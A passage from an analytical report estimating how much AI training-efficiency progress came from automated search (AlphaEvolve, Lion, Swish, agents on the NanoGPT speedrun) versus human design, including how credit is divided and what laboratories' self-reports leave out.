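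METR also used Claude's help to sort the records by where the idea came from. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7x speedup, ideas they adapted gave 3.0x, and ideas invented in the speedrun gave 1.6x. On a log scale, imports account for a little over half of the total speedup and inventions for about one seventh. METR counted only Muon as invented among the first 20 records, compared with a third of the later ones. Early contestants were largely updating a 2019 design, so the dates of their records show when they used an idea, which was often later than when someone discovered it.

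METR's classification does not separate imported ideas that people designed from those a program found. Separating them requires going through the records. Five steps account for half of the total on a log scale.

| Change | Time before and after (minutes) | Gain | Log share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43x | 10.4% |
| Muon and its first improvements | 31.4 to 22.3 | 1.41x | 9.9% |
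| Squared ReLU and three other changes | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47x | 11.1% |
| Skip connections, momentum warm-up, a soft cap on outputs | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32x | 8.0% |
| FlexAttention | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43x | 10.4% |

### How much of the speedup came from search

Squared ReLU, which entered with the fifth record in October 2024, is the clearest candidate for a component found by automated search. Jordan and colleagues name no source for it in their log, but it probably came from Primer, which had recommended the same function for language models three years earlier. METR groups squared ReLU with the ideas that early contestants imported or adapted from published research.

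The same record made three other changes. It padded the table that turns tokens into numbers, started some layers with parameters of zero, and normalized the queries and keys, which are the two sets of numbers that attention compares. Nobody published the time for each change alone. If squared ReLU produced the whole 1.47x, its log share of the speedup would be:

ln(22.3/15.2) / ln(45/1.43) ≈ 11%

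If the four changes contributed equally on a log scale, squared ReLU's gain would be 1.10x and its share about 2.8%. The true figure could be lower, since the Tencent test found only a small benefit over SwiGLU. But that test used a stronger baseline than the speedrun, which started from a GPT-2 design with no gate, and Primer reported larger gains over ungated transformers.

The total also depends on the starting date. METR cites two estimates of the gain since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019. Whitfill's is 707x in time, and Gundlach's is about 75x in cost. On a log scale, the fifth record's entire gain would be 5.8% of Whitfill's estimate and 8.9% of Gundlach's.

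A smaller contribution came from software that tunes itself. PyTorch has an option that tries different settings for a GPU's low-level programs, called kernels, and keeps the fastest. It saved about 3 seconds on a run of about 3 minutes, a log share of roughly 0.5%, but added about 25 minutes of preparation that the contest did not time. Recovering that time would take about 500 runs, assuming people could reuse the tuned kernels. The organizers banned the option from the main contest after record 21, so it contributes nothing to the final time, but they still allow it in a second contest for a larger model.

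Counting tuned settings as search could raise the share further. The second record gained 1.43x by tuning the learning rate and adding rotary encoding, and its log share is nearly as large as the fifth's. But the log does not show whether a program or a person did the tuning. If a program did, and search got full credit for both the second and fifth records, the share would be about 22%. That is an upper limit for these two records, and people probably deserve credit for most of it. Four later records are credited to an AI agent alongside a human contributor and would add a little more.

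Muon's design owes much to experiment. Jordan and colleagues trace its central calculation to a draft by Bernstein and Newhouse, who had worked out the theory. Jordan's group then settled many of the details, including where to apply momentum and which polynomial to use, by trial in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10 images. This report counts Muon as a human design because people ran those trials and chose what to test next, though a program could have run many of the same tests.

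### Whether speedrun gains carry over to larger models

The speedrun's main model has 124 million parameters. Jordan and colleagues concede that some of the winning methods probably won't work at scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the soft cap on outputs. In October 2024, they scaled the recipe they had at the time to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. The run cost $233, while Karpathy's replication cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At that point, the small model was training about 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as it had at the start of the speedrun. The two comparisons use different targets, but they suggest that much of the gain carried over to a model twelve times as large.

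The second contest gives similar evidence. It started with a 350-million-parameter model that took 5.8 hours to reach a lower loss of 2.92. The first new record used an enlarged version of the small model's recipe and took 29.3 minutes, about 12 times faster. Gundlach could not divide this gain into categories because so many changes arrived together. Later changes cut the time to 24.5 minutes by April 2025.

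Gundlach found slightly larger gains in the smaller models. He suspects that some speedrun changes, such as finely tuned learning rates, work only at one size. He also estimates that efficiency at the GPT-2 scale improved about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026. This is almost the same as the 1.58x a year that the component tests imply for runs of about 10^18 FLOP. But from 2019 to 2023, where the two estimates overlap, the speedrun rate implies a 6.8x gain and the component tests only 2.85x. Gundlach attributes the difference partly to contestants optimizing for the benchmark and partly to innovations that the component tests missed.

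## Laboratories' reports of search in their own training systems

The closed laboratories that Barnett's list leaves out have published a few figures about their own work. Some measure algorithmic progress in the strict sense, which is a fall in the operations needed for the same result. Most measure either how fast chips do the same arithmetic or how much research each person does. Extra research affects training only later, through whatever it finds. Figures of these last two kinds can't be used directly to calculate a log share.

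### How AlphaEvolve changes a program

The most specific figure comes from AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system in which language models edit code. An engineer marks the parts of a program that the system may rewrite and supplies a function that scores the result. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks one program from its database to edit, and several others to serve as examples.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, along with any background the engineer has written.
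3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and scores the new program, often on small tests first so that weak candidates drop out early.
5. It stores the new program and its score in the database, where later rounds can build on it.

Novikov and colleagues used two models in AlphaEvolve, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to supply occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, compared with millions for FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, so it can spend around 100 compute-hours testing each one. The scoring function has to run without human help, which rules out problems that need manual experiments.

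### The cut in Gemini's training time

Training Gemini involves multiplying large matrices. The software that does this, called a kernel, splits each multiplication into smaller blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the surrounding operations. Before AlphaEvolve, Google's engineers could either run an automatic search over tile sizes, which they had to repeat for every new shape, or write a general rule by hand. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve improve the rule. They scored each version by the kernel's measured running time on TPUs, using matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users. They used half of the shapes to guide the search and the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes.

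The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Google put it into production. As a gain in running time, this is:

1 / 0.99 ≈ 1.010

ln(1.010) / ln(3) ≈ 0.9%

At the trend rate of about 3x a year, the gain equals 0.9% of a year's progress, or a little over three days. At 10x a year, Ho's best guess for recent gains, it equals less than two days. This comparison overstates the gain, because the 3x trend is measured in operations and the new rule doesn't change how many are needed. The gain would be zero by Hernandez and Brown's measure.

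If a 23% speedup of this kernel cut total training time by 1%, the kernel took up only about 5% of that time, allowing for rounding. Making it infinitely fast would therefore have saved about 5%.

Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve also reduced the time needed to optimize the kernel from several months of dedicated engineering to days of automated experiments, although their announcement gives the manual effort as "weeks". By either estimate, AlphaEvolve saved far more engineering time than training time.

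Three other results from the same paper had little or no effect on training operations. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity across Google's data centers, which benefits everything Google runs. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster, but for a model that was already serving users. And it found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method. This reduces the number of operations, but Novikov and colleagues present it as a mathematical result and don't claim to have used it to train Gemini.

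### AlphaEvolve in 2026

A year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. They gave no new figure for Gemini's training. Google Cloud, which now offers the system to customers, still cites the original figures of 23% and 1%.

The training gains in the 2026 update come from customers. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest transformers and doubled the training speed while improving the model's quality. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, a 2x gain is about 63% of a year's progress on a log scale. The chemistry software company Schrödinger reported a speedup of about 4x in training and running models that predict the forces between atoms. Neither figure comes with a description of the starting code, so the gains could reflect inefficient code as much as good search. Google's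 kernel engineers had already tuned the code that AlphaEvolve improved by 23%, and a company with fewer specialists may have code with much more room for improvement. Since Klarna's model also got better, the 2x may combine faster execution with a change to the model or its training, and only that change could be algorithmic progress.

People still do a lot of work around each automated search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a search over about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. The researchers designed the test environment, ran a small search, and checked the results on measures the search had not optimized. They then worked out why those measures lagged, ran a larger search, and fixed new computing bottlenecks. They also had to train each candidate several times to reduce the effect of luck on its score.

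### Agents on public training runs

Outsiders can assess progress better in public contests, where anyone can see the starting point and the target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the records credited jointly to a human and an AI agent were set in late 2025 and early 2026. METR describes the agents' contributions so far as "relatively shallow".

Agents did more in a later experiment on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.7, worked for two weeks on the company's idle machines. They could change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial parameter values and some hyperparameters. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the Claude agent set the record at 2,930.

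2990 / 2930 ≈ 1.02

Gundlach estimated that efficiency at the GPT-2 scale improved about 1.6x a year, and at that rate a gain of 1.02x takes about 16 days. Two weeks of agent work on one small part of the training recipe therefore produced roughly two weeks of progress at the trend rate. The gain is in training steps, so an optimizer that does more arithmetic per step could cancel some of it.

The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, or 1.4 GPU-hours per run. If the changes saved 2% per run, it would take about 500,000 further runs of the same task to save as much compute as the search used. Fewer runs would be needed if the changes carried over to larger models, which this experiment did not test. With so many attempts, some runs will reach the target early by luck, so a gain this small needs repeated runs to confirm it.

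The agents also relied on human work. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about agents running speedrun experiments, Bakouch (2026) said that the agents did well when told to collect recent human records and improve on them, but had more difficulty on a separate track that required them to beat the record using only novel ideas. Improvements on human records are close to what METR calls adapted ideas, and part of the credit for them belongs to the people who set those records.

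### Anthropic's training-code task

The largest speedup that any laboratory has reported for its own models comes from an Anthropic test, which the company did not present as a gain in its own training. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

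The task measures how well a model optimizes the running time of one piece of code. In a footnote, Anthropic says the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speedup. Read that way, the 52x result from this single exercise would equal 3.6 years of progress at 3x a year. The 1% saving at Google suggests that no frontier training code has that much room for improvement.

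The comparison between models is more informative than the comparison with humans, since the models all start from the same code. Anthropic gives no figure for what a researcher could reach in a week or a month, and a person who had found the first 4x might take more or less time to find the next 4x. The code isn't public, so other researchers cannot run the test on other companies' models or on human volunteers.

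A second Anthropic experiment was closer to research. Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and were scored by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a difficulty the Lion search also had.

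### Research done per person

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026. Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x.

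Anthropic tested models' research judgement on 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour, deliberately selected because the human had chosen badly. A model saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the human's next step was better. The best model's suggestions won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the human's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

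OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use AI. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart from its September report, reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), shows the median researcher spending about $600 a day on coding agents by late August, compared with almost nothing in February. Heavy spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it is weak evidence of how many efficiency gains the agents found.

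### Whether the gains feed back into progress

If AI makes research faster, and research makes AI better, the process could speed itself up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong this loop would have to be. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public scale that grew out of the Rosetta Stone study of benchmarks. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

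R × r × K > 1

R, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so R is about 1. K is the number of index points gained when training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as extra compute does. r is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. With these values, r has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

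For the actual value of r, they took the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely too high. They also note that labour is only one input to research, so a given speedup in people's tasks raises research output by less. The upper end of METR's survey, 2x, would give about 4% per point.

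The threshold is less certain than this suggests. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, R rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The reported 4x would then be enough. The 9% is an average over more than a year in which the models improved quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues think r is probably rising. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

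The loop includes everything AI does for researchers, from fixing bugs to writing tools, so even an exact value of r would not give the share of progress found by automated search. But r is relevant to how fast that share could grow.

### What self-reports leave out

A laboratory chooses the baseline for its own comparison. Google's 23% is relative to a rule its experts wrote, and nobody outside the company knows how good that rule was or how much another month of their work would have improved it. Such comparisons also leave out what would have happened without the search. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, and Google's chip designers adopted the change. Novikov and colleagues disclose that software used later in chip design had independently found the same improvement, so the search contributed almost nothing to the final chip. The later software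 happened to provide a comparison that most self-reports lack.

Reports of successes also need a count of the attempts. Novikov and colleagues give one for mathematics, where they tried more than 50 open problems, matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. They also describe four engineering problems in Google's own systems, all of which ended in an improvement, but they don't state how many others they tried. If they had tried 40 in total, the four successes would be much less impressive, and the compute spent on the other 36 would have to be counted too. Customer stories on a sales page are an even more selective sample.

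Outsiders cannot repeat the tests either. Checking the 1% would take Google's kernel, its mixture of matrix shapes and its TPUs, and checking the 4x would take a trial in which some of Anthropic's staff worked without AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial to measure how much productivity rises with extra capability. They also say that the most useful figures companies could publish include the share of technical advances produced by AI and the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories. These two figures would nearly answer how much progress comes from search, at least for recent years. No laboratory has published the breakdown of its efficiency gains that this would require.

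### Why developers expect the contribution to grow

Anthropic's main argument is that most AI progress is incremental. It says researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that models are increasingly good at this kind of work. It cites the transformer and mixture-of-experts models as rare exceptions that arrived years apart. It also argues that progress would speed up even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because each person could direct much more work. Novikov and colleagues found in tests that AlphaEvolve did better with a stronger language model, so each new model should make the search more effective without any change to the rest of the system.

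The component tests are evidence against the claim that incremental work matters most. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer and mixture-of-experts designs together account for about four fifths of the gain on a log scale. The reconstruction probably misses many minor improvements, so the true proportion may be lower. A search that found only incremental gains could also still matter a lot between breakthroughs.

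The gains from search are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, while other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude. If AI speeds up only one part of training, the rest soon takes up most of the time. They expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, as in optimizing the software that runs a model, and smaller ones in designing architectures, where a proper test may require a large training run.

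Anthropic has met a similar limit, with human code review becoming a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code. Compute for experiments could be another bottleneck, because an agent that proposes ten times as many ideas still needs the compute to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

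## How the share changes with the rule for dividing credit

Even a laboratory that published a full breakdown of its efficiency gains would have to decide how to credit the gains that people and search programs produced together. Some of these decisions change the share credited to search by only a point or two, but others, for example counting a large sweep of training runs as search, would raise the language-model share from about 2% to about 18%.

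### Dividing a gain that two components share

Suppose a human-designed component makes training an old model 2x as efficient, and a searched component makes it 1.5x as efficient. Suppose also that they partly do the same job, so together they give a 2.4x gain instead of the 3x they would give if they worked independently.

Order of arrival gives each component whatever it added when it appeared. If the human design came first, it receives its full 2x, and the searched component receives the remaining 1.2x:

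ln(1.2) / ln(2.4) ≈ 21%

If the searched component had been added first, its share would be 46%. Another rule is to remove one component at a time from the finished model. The model loses 1.2x without the searched component and 1.6x without the human one, which leaves a quarter of the gain credited to neither. The Shapley value averages the searched component's share over both orders, giving 34%.

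| Rule | Human-designed component | Searched component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival, human design first | 79% | 21% | 100% |
| Order of arrival, searched component first | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| Removal one at a time | 54% | 21% | 75% |
| Shapley value | 66% | 34% | 100% |
| Shrinking both separate gains in proportion | 63% | 37% | 100% |

Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, studied the same problem with competing solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. If a solver's credit is what the collection loses when it is removed, near-copies get little credit, and two identical solvers each get zero. In one part of a 2014 competition, at least one of the other 32 solvers also solved every problem that a solver called SparrowToRiss did. SparrowToRiss still had the highest Shapley value,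 because it did well on problems that few others could handle. Fréchette and colleagues prefer the Shapley value partly because its shares always add up to the total and a component that never makes a difference gets nothing.

The Shapley value ignores dates, however. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, point out that new algorithms are often modified versions of older ones, and the Shapley value splits the credit for what the older one could already do between the two. Their temporal Shapley value averages only over orders that match the dates of publication. They tried both on versions of quicksort, a method of sorting lists. The ordinary Shapley value ranked the fastest version, from 2009, first, while the temporal one ranked a 1961 version first because that version had improved most on what came before.

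The choice of rule makes a large difference for EfficientNet-B0, which reuses MobileNetV2's building block. MobileNetV2 gave a 13x gain over AlexNet, and EfficientNet-B0 gave 44x. An ordinary Shapley split between the two networks divides the 13x equally on a log scale, since either could have supplied it, so EfficientNet-B0 gets 66% of the credit. Dividing credit by order of arrival gives it 32%, or 15.5% if the ShuffleNets are also counted. Order of arrival is the better rule for a question about history, because the Shapley split credits search with savings that developers already had.

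Removing components one at a time gives them too much credit when they work better together. For the four later transformer components, the shares would add up to about 440%, because their joint gain was only 1.33x. A Shapley split of the four would need results for all 16 combinations, but Gundlach and colleagues trained only the complete model, versions with one part changed, and the Retro Transformer.

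SwiGLU can still receive at most the whole 1.33x, as long as the shares add up to the joint gain and none is negative. That is 3.5% of the 3,360x on a log scale. With the 2.7x from the individual training curves, the limit would be about 11%.

### Whether people would have found the same thing

A stricter rule credits search only with what people would not have found without it. Swish is the best example for this argument. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, reached a very similar function by reasoning about dropout. They imagined a network that randomly keeps or drops each input, with a better chance of keeping larger ones, and took the average result as their activation function. To compute it quickly, they suggested an approximation:

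GELU(x) ≈ x × sigmoid(1.702x)

This is Swish with β set to 1.702. The GELU paper also reports that β = 1 did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. The paper was revised as late as 2023, so these remarks may be newer than GELU itself, but Elfwing and colleagues had published the β = 1 version before the search.

The adjustable β, the new part of Swish, also seems to have added little. When Ramachandran and colleagues let a mobile-sized NASNet learn β, the values clustered around 1. On CIFAR-10, Swish with β fixed at 1 matched or beat the adjustable version in all three large networks they tested. The search also found stranger functions that people had probably not considered, such as cos(x) − x, which beat ReLU on one of the three networks and lost to it on the other two.

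Choosing and testing a known formula is also a contribution, since a formula that nobody uses saves no compute. Hendrycks and Gimpel had ranked the β = 1 version below their own function, GELU. Ramachandran and colleagues compared Swish with seven other activation functions on a range of image and translation models, which gave developers a reason to adopt it. But developers could have put GELU in the gate instead, so the search probably didn't save them many operations.

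Crediting search for the time it saved also works poorly for a total over a fixed period. If a search finds a 1.2x improvement two years before people would have, developers benefit from the search only for those two years. By this rule, a total for 2012 to 2023 should include a searched component only if people would still not have found it by 2023.

Lion is harder to dismiss this way. The most similar optimizers designed by people appeared in 2018, and nobody seems to have published Lion's exact rule in the five years before the search found it. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, describes Lion as notable because its formula is compact and people can read and analyse it. It is easy to imagine a person writing such a formula, but that isn't evidence that anyone was about to. Whether someone would soon have found it matters mostly for the share in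 images, since Lion adds almost nothing to the language-model share either way.

A rule that discounts replaceable designs has to apply to human designs too. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, Tillman considers what would happen if nobody had invented the transformer. He argues that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100x instead of 1,000x, so somebody would soon notice. If he is right, the transformer was also replaceable, and much of its 72% share of the gain should go to the growth in compute that made it easy to spot. Discounting Swish for being replaceable while giving the transformer full credit would bias the share against search.

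### How much of a searched gain belongs to people

People also choose the search space, so some of the gain from a searched component is theirs. One way to divide it is to credit people with the gain from a random design in the space and the search program with the rest. If a random design is 1.6x as efficient as the old design and the program finds one that is 1.8x as efficient, the program added a factor of 1.125, or 20% of the gain on a log scale.

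The Shapley value halves the program's share to 10%. It averages the program's contribution over both orders, and a program that comes first has no space to search, so it contributes nothing. The program would therefore get only half the credit even if a random design were no better than the old one. Applied to the image record, this rule would cut search's share from 15.5% to less than 8%. The exact figure depends on how much compute random designs from EfficientNet's space need to reach a given accuracy, and no published test settles that.

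Splitting credit equally between people and the search seems to give people too much in some cases. Lion's search space was worth very little on its own, since random programs from it did worse than AdamW. The valuable human input was AdamW, which the search started from, and any comparison between Lion and AdamW already subtracts its contribution. Human designers also build on earlier work, yet nobody gives half of MobileNetV2's gain to the people who invented its channel-by-channel filters, although the network would not exist without those filters.

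Human designs also depend partly on automated tuning. To compare transformers with LSTMs fairly, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, which took 88 short training runs per type of network. They fitted a curve to the results, took its lowest point as the best learning rate, and then fitted a formula to predict the best rate for other sizes. Such tuning can determine whether a design works at all. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD on more than 128 examples per step.

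If tuning programs got a share of the credit for every design that needs them, search could get half of the credit for the transformer by the reasoning above. This is absurd, and Byrnes suggests why in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Everyone knows that settings matter, so developers have always kept them close to their best values. Because both the old model and the new one were tuned, the benefit of tuning cancels out when they are compared, and only an improvement in tuning counts as progress.

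Developers have not always tuned well, though. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe sped up one small language model by up to 2x. If automated tuning had delivered a lasting 2x, its log share of 3,360x would be about 8.5%, larger than that of any searched component. But that speedup was tested on only one model size, and the 3,360x comes from models that Gundlach and colleagues had already tuned, so the 3,360x probably includes little of this gain.

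### Sweeps and the Chinchilla correction

Byrnes names one exception to his rule that settings have stayed close to their best values, which is the balance between model size and training text. The Chinchilla work corrected it in 2022. He calls the work that exposed the error a hyperparameter sweep, and a very expensive one because it involved many large training runs. Counting it as search adds a great deal:

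ln(3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 16%

The share falls from 21% to 12% as the total rises from 485x to 35,860x, the range in Gundlach and colleagues' main sensitivity test. The 3.7x gain also applies only to the 2023 budget. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP and roughly 18x at 10^24 FLOP.

The Chinchilla result arguably counts as automated search, because researchers trained models with many combinations of size and data and used the results to find the best mix. Tan and Le chose EfficientNet's scaling constants in much the same way, with a small grid search, and most people would call that automated tuning. It would be odd to exclude the Chinchilla runs just because they were larger.

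The argument against counting this as automated search is that people did the important parts. They decided which models to train, chose the form of the equation, fitted it to the results and concluded that the older advice was wrong. No program used earlier scores to propose the next candidate. The result was a general rule for dividing a budget, which developers could apply to models nobody had yet trained, whereas a search normally returns the best design it has tested.

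The correction also repaired an error from the earlier training runs behind the Kaplan rule. If the 2022 runs count as search and are credited with a 3.7x gain, the 2020 runs should count too, and the loss from them should be subtracted. The gain and the loss then cancel, at least compared with a developer who had balanced the budget correctly from the start. This seems a good reason to leave the 16% out of the main estimate, although someone using the broadest definition of search could reasonably include it.

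### Small test tasks and gains that grow with scale

About 88% of the reconstructed language-model gain, on a log scale, comes from changes that help more as the compute budget grows. Searches are poorly suited to finding such changes because they score candidates on small tasks. Scoring every candidate in the Lion search at full size would have taken about 30 million TPU-days instead of 3,000.

Suppose one change has a gain of 0.9x at 10^15 FLOP, making training slightly worse, but its gain rises by 26% with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^22 FLOP, its gain is about 4.5x. Another change has a gain of 1.1x at 10^15 FLOP, but its gain falls by 10% with every tenfold increase, to about 0.5x at 10^22 FLOP. A program that scores candidates at 10^15 FLOP would keep the second change and reject the first, even though only the first helps at the larger budget. *Navigating LLM Valley* recommends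 especially careful validation of discovered optimizers across model sizes, since the small tasks may not match full-scale training in their gradients or hardware limits.

Human researchers can also miss the value of an improvement when they test it on small models. Multi-query attention, a human design, saves memory in the same way as its successor, grouped-query attention. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its value was not obvious until models grew. The Kaplan rule was also wrong partly because its test models were small.

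A person can keep an idea that scores badly on a small test if they have reason to expect it to work later, such as a calculation of how much memory a larger model will need. A search program keeps only what raises the score, unless people build that reason into the scoring function.

The small test doesn't explain everything that searches missed. At around 10^15 FLOP, a modern transformer was already 7.9x as efficient as an LSTM, so a program that had proposed something like a transformer would have kept it. The obstacle was more likely the search space, because a program that edits LSTM cells or chooses among known layers is unlikely to produce a design without the running summary.

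Tillman expects compute growth to make discovery easier. He argues that with each increase in compute, some improvements that were too weak to notice gain enough of an advantage to be obvious even to researchers with less judgement. This would suit automated search, which can try many candidates but is poor at predicting which ones will scale. However, a developer whose largest runs grow tenfold can usually run tests only about ten times larger, so the gap between the tests and the largest runs may stay just as wide.

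Improvements whose gains grow with scale also shrink the shares of improvements whose gains don't. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers gains about 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM, even if nobody changes the algorithm. Measured against a transformer without those layers, the same series gains a constant 2x, with no yearly progress. Even without any new invention, five more years at 63% would multiply the total by about 11.5 and lower SwiGLU's uncorrected log share from 1.9% to 1.5%.

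The 2x estimate for mixture-of-experts designs may also be too low. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7x for 10^22 FLOP and 20x for 10^20 FLOP, and both found that the gain grows with compute. Using 7x instead of 2x would raise the total to about 11,800x, and all of the increase would come from human design.

### Gains that the totals leave out

The 3,360x figure covers only operations in pretraining, and only some of the changes that reduce them. The table lists the main omissions and how including each would probably change search's share.

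| Omitted gain | Examples | Effect on search's share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizers and training data | 1.68x and up to 3x | Lowers it |
| Longer reasoning before an answer | About 10x | Lowers it |
| Stable training | RMSNorm, learning-rate schedules | Lowers it |
| Memory and long inputs | Multi-query attention, Lion | Probably lowers it |
| Software for particular chips | FlashAttention, AlphaEvolve's kernel rule | Unclear |
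| Faster use of trained models | Small models trained on larger ones' outputs, searched phone networks | Unclear |
| Better tuning | Learning-rate sweeps | Raises it, if tuning counts as search |
| Tasks other than language modelling | Lion in advertising and image models | Raises it |

Gundlach and colleagues took their figures for tokenizers and data from other studies and left both out of the total because the figures are so uncertain. Byrnes doubts the tokenizer figure, which he thinks comes from using a tokenizer built for English on text in many languages. Including both at full value would raise the total to about 17,000x and lower SwiGLU's uncorrected share to 1.6%. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as a 10x increase in pretraining compute. Adding that would lower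 the share to about 1.3%. Developers may use automated filters and generated text to improve their data, but this is not a search over model designs, and nobody has measured how much of the data gain came from these methods.

Stability is harder to quantify. A failed run wastes all the compute it used, so counting operations probably gives too little credit to the people who designed RMSNorm and the learning-rate schedules.

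Counting memory savings could raise or lower search's share. The language-model total gives search no credit for the memory that Lion saves, but the largest memory savings for long inputs probably come from multi-query attention and its successors, which people designed. Byrnes considers such methods very important but could find no clear measurement of their value.

Automated search's best-documented recent success at a frontier laboratory was in software for particular chips, but it cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. FlashAttention, a human design, sped up some training setups by about 3x. Byrnes guesses that optimizing software for particular chips can give about 20x over a hasty first version, and perhaps 3x over one that developers have improved for many months. Search may well account for a larger share of these gains than of the fall in operations.

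Search's share of the credit for making trained models faster to run is equally uncertain. Byrnes accepts an estimate that the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about 3x a year, but he thinks the main reason is that developers train small models on the outputs of larger ones. If so, search deserves little of the credit for this gain in language models. It probably deserves more for image models on phones, where designers built searches that took running time into account.

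Search also has successes in areas that none of the totals cover. Chen and colleagues reported that Google uses Lion in the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. They also reported that replacing Adafactor with Lion in a model that links images with text raised accuracy on ImageNet from 85.7% to 88.3%, without any training on ImageNet's labels. Neither result is a compute-equivalent gain that could go into a log share.

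For image classifiers, counting operations favours search, because EfficientNets use fewer operations but train slowly on TPUs and GPUs. EfficientNet might have received no credit if progress had been measured in chip time, and more credit if it had been measured on phones.
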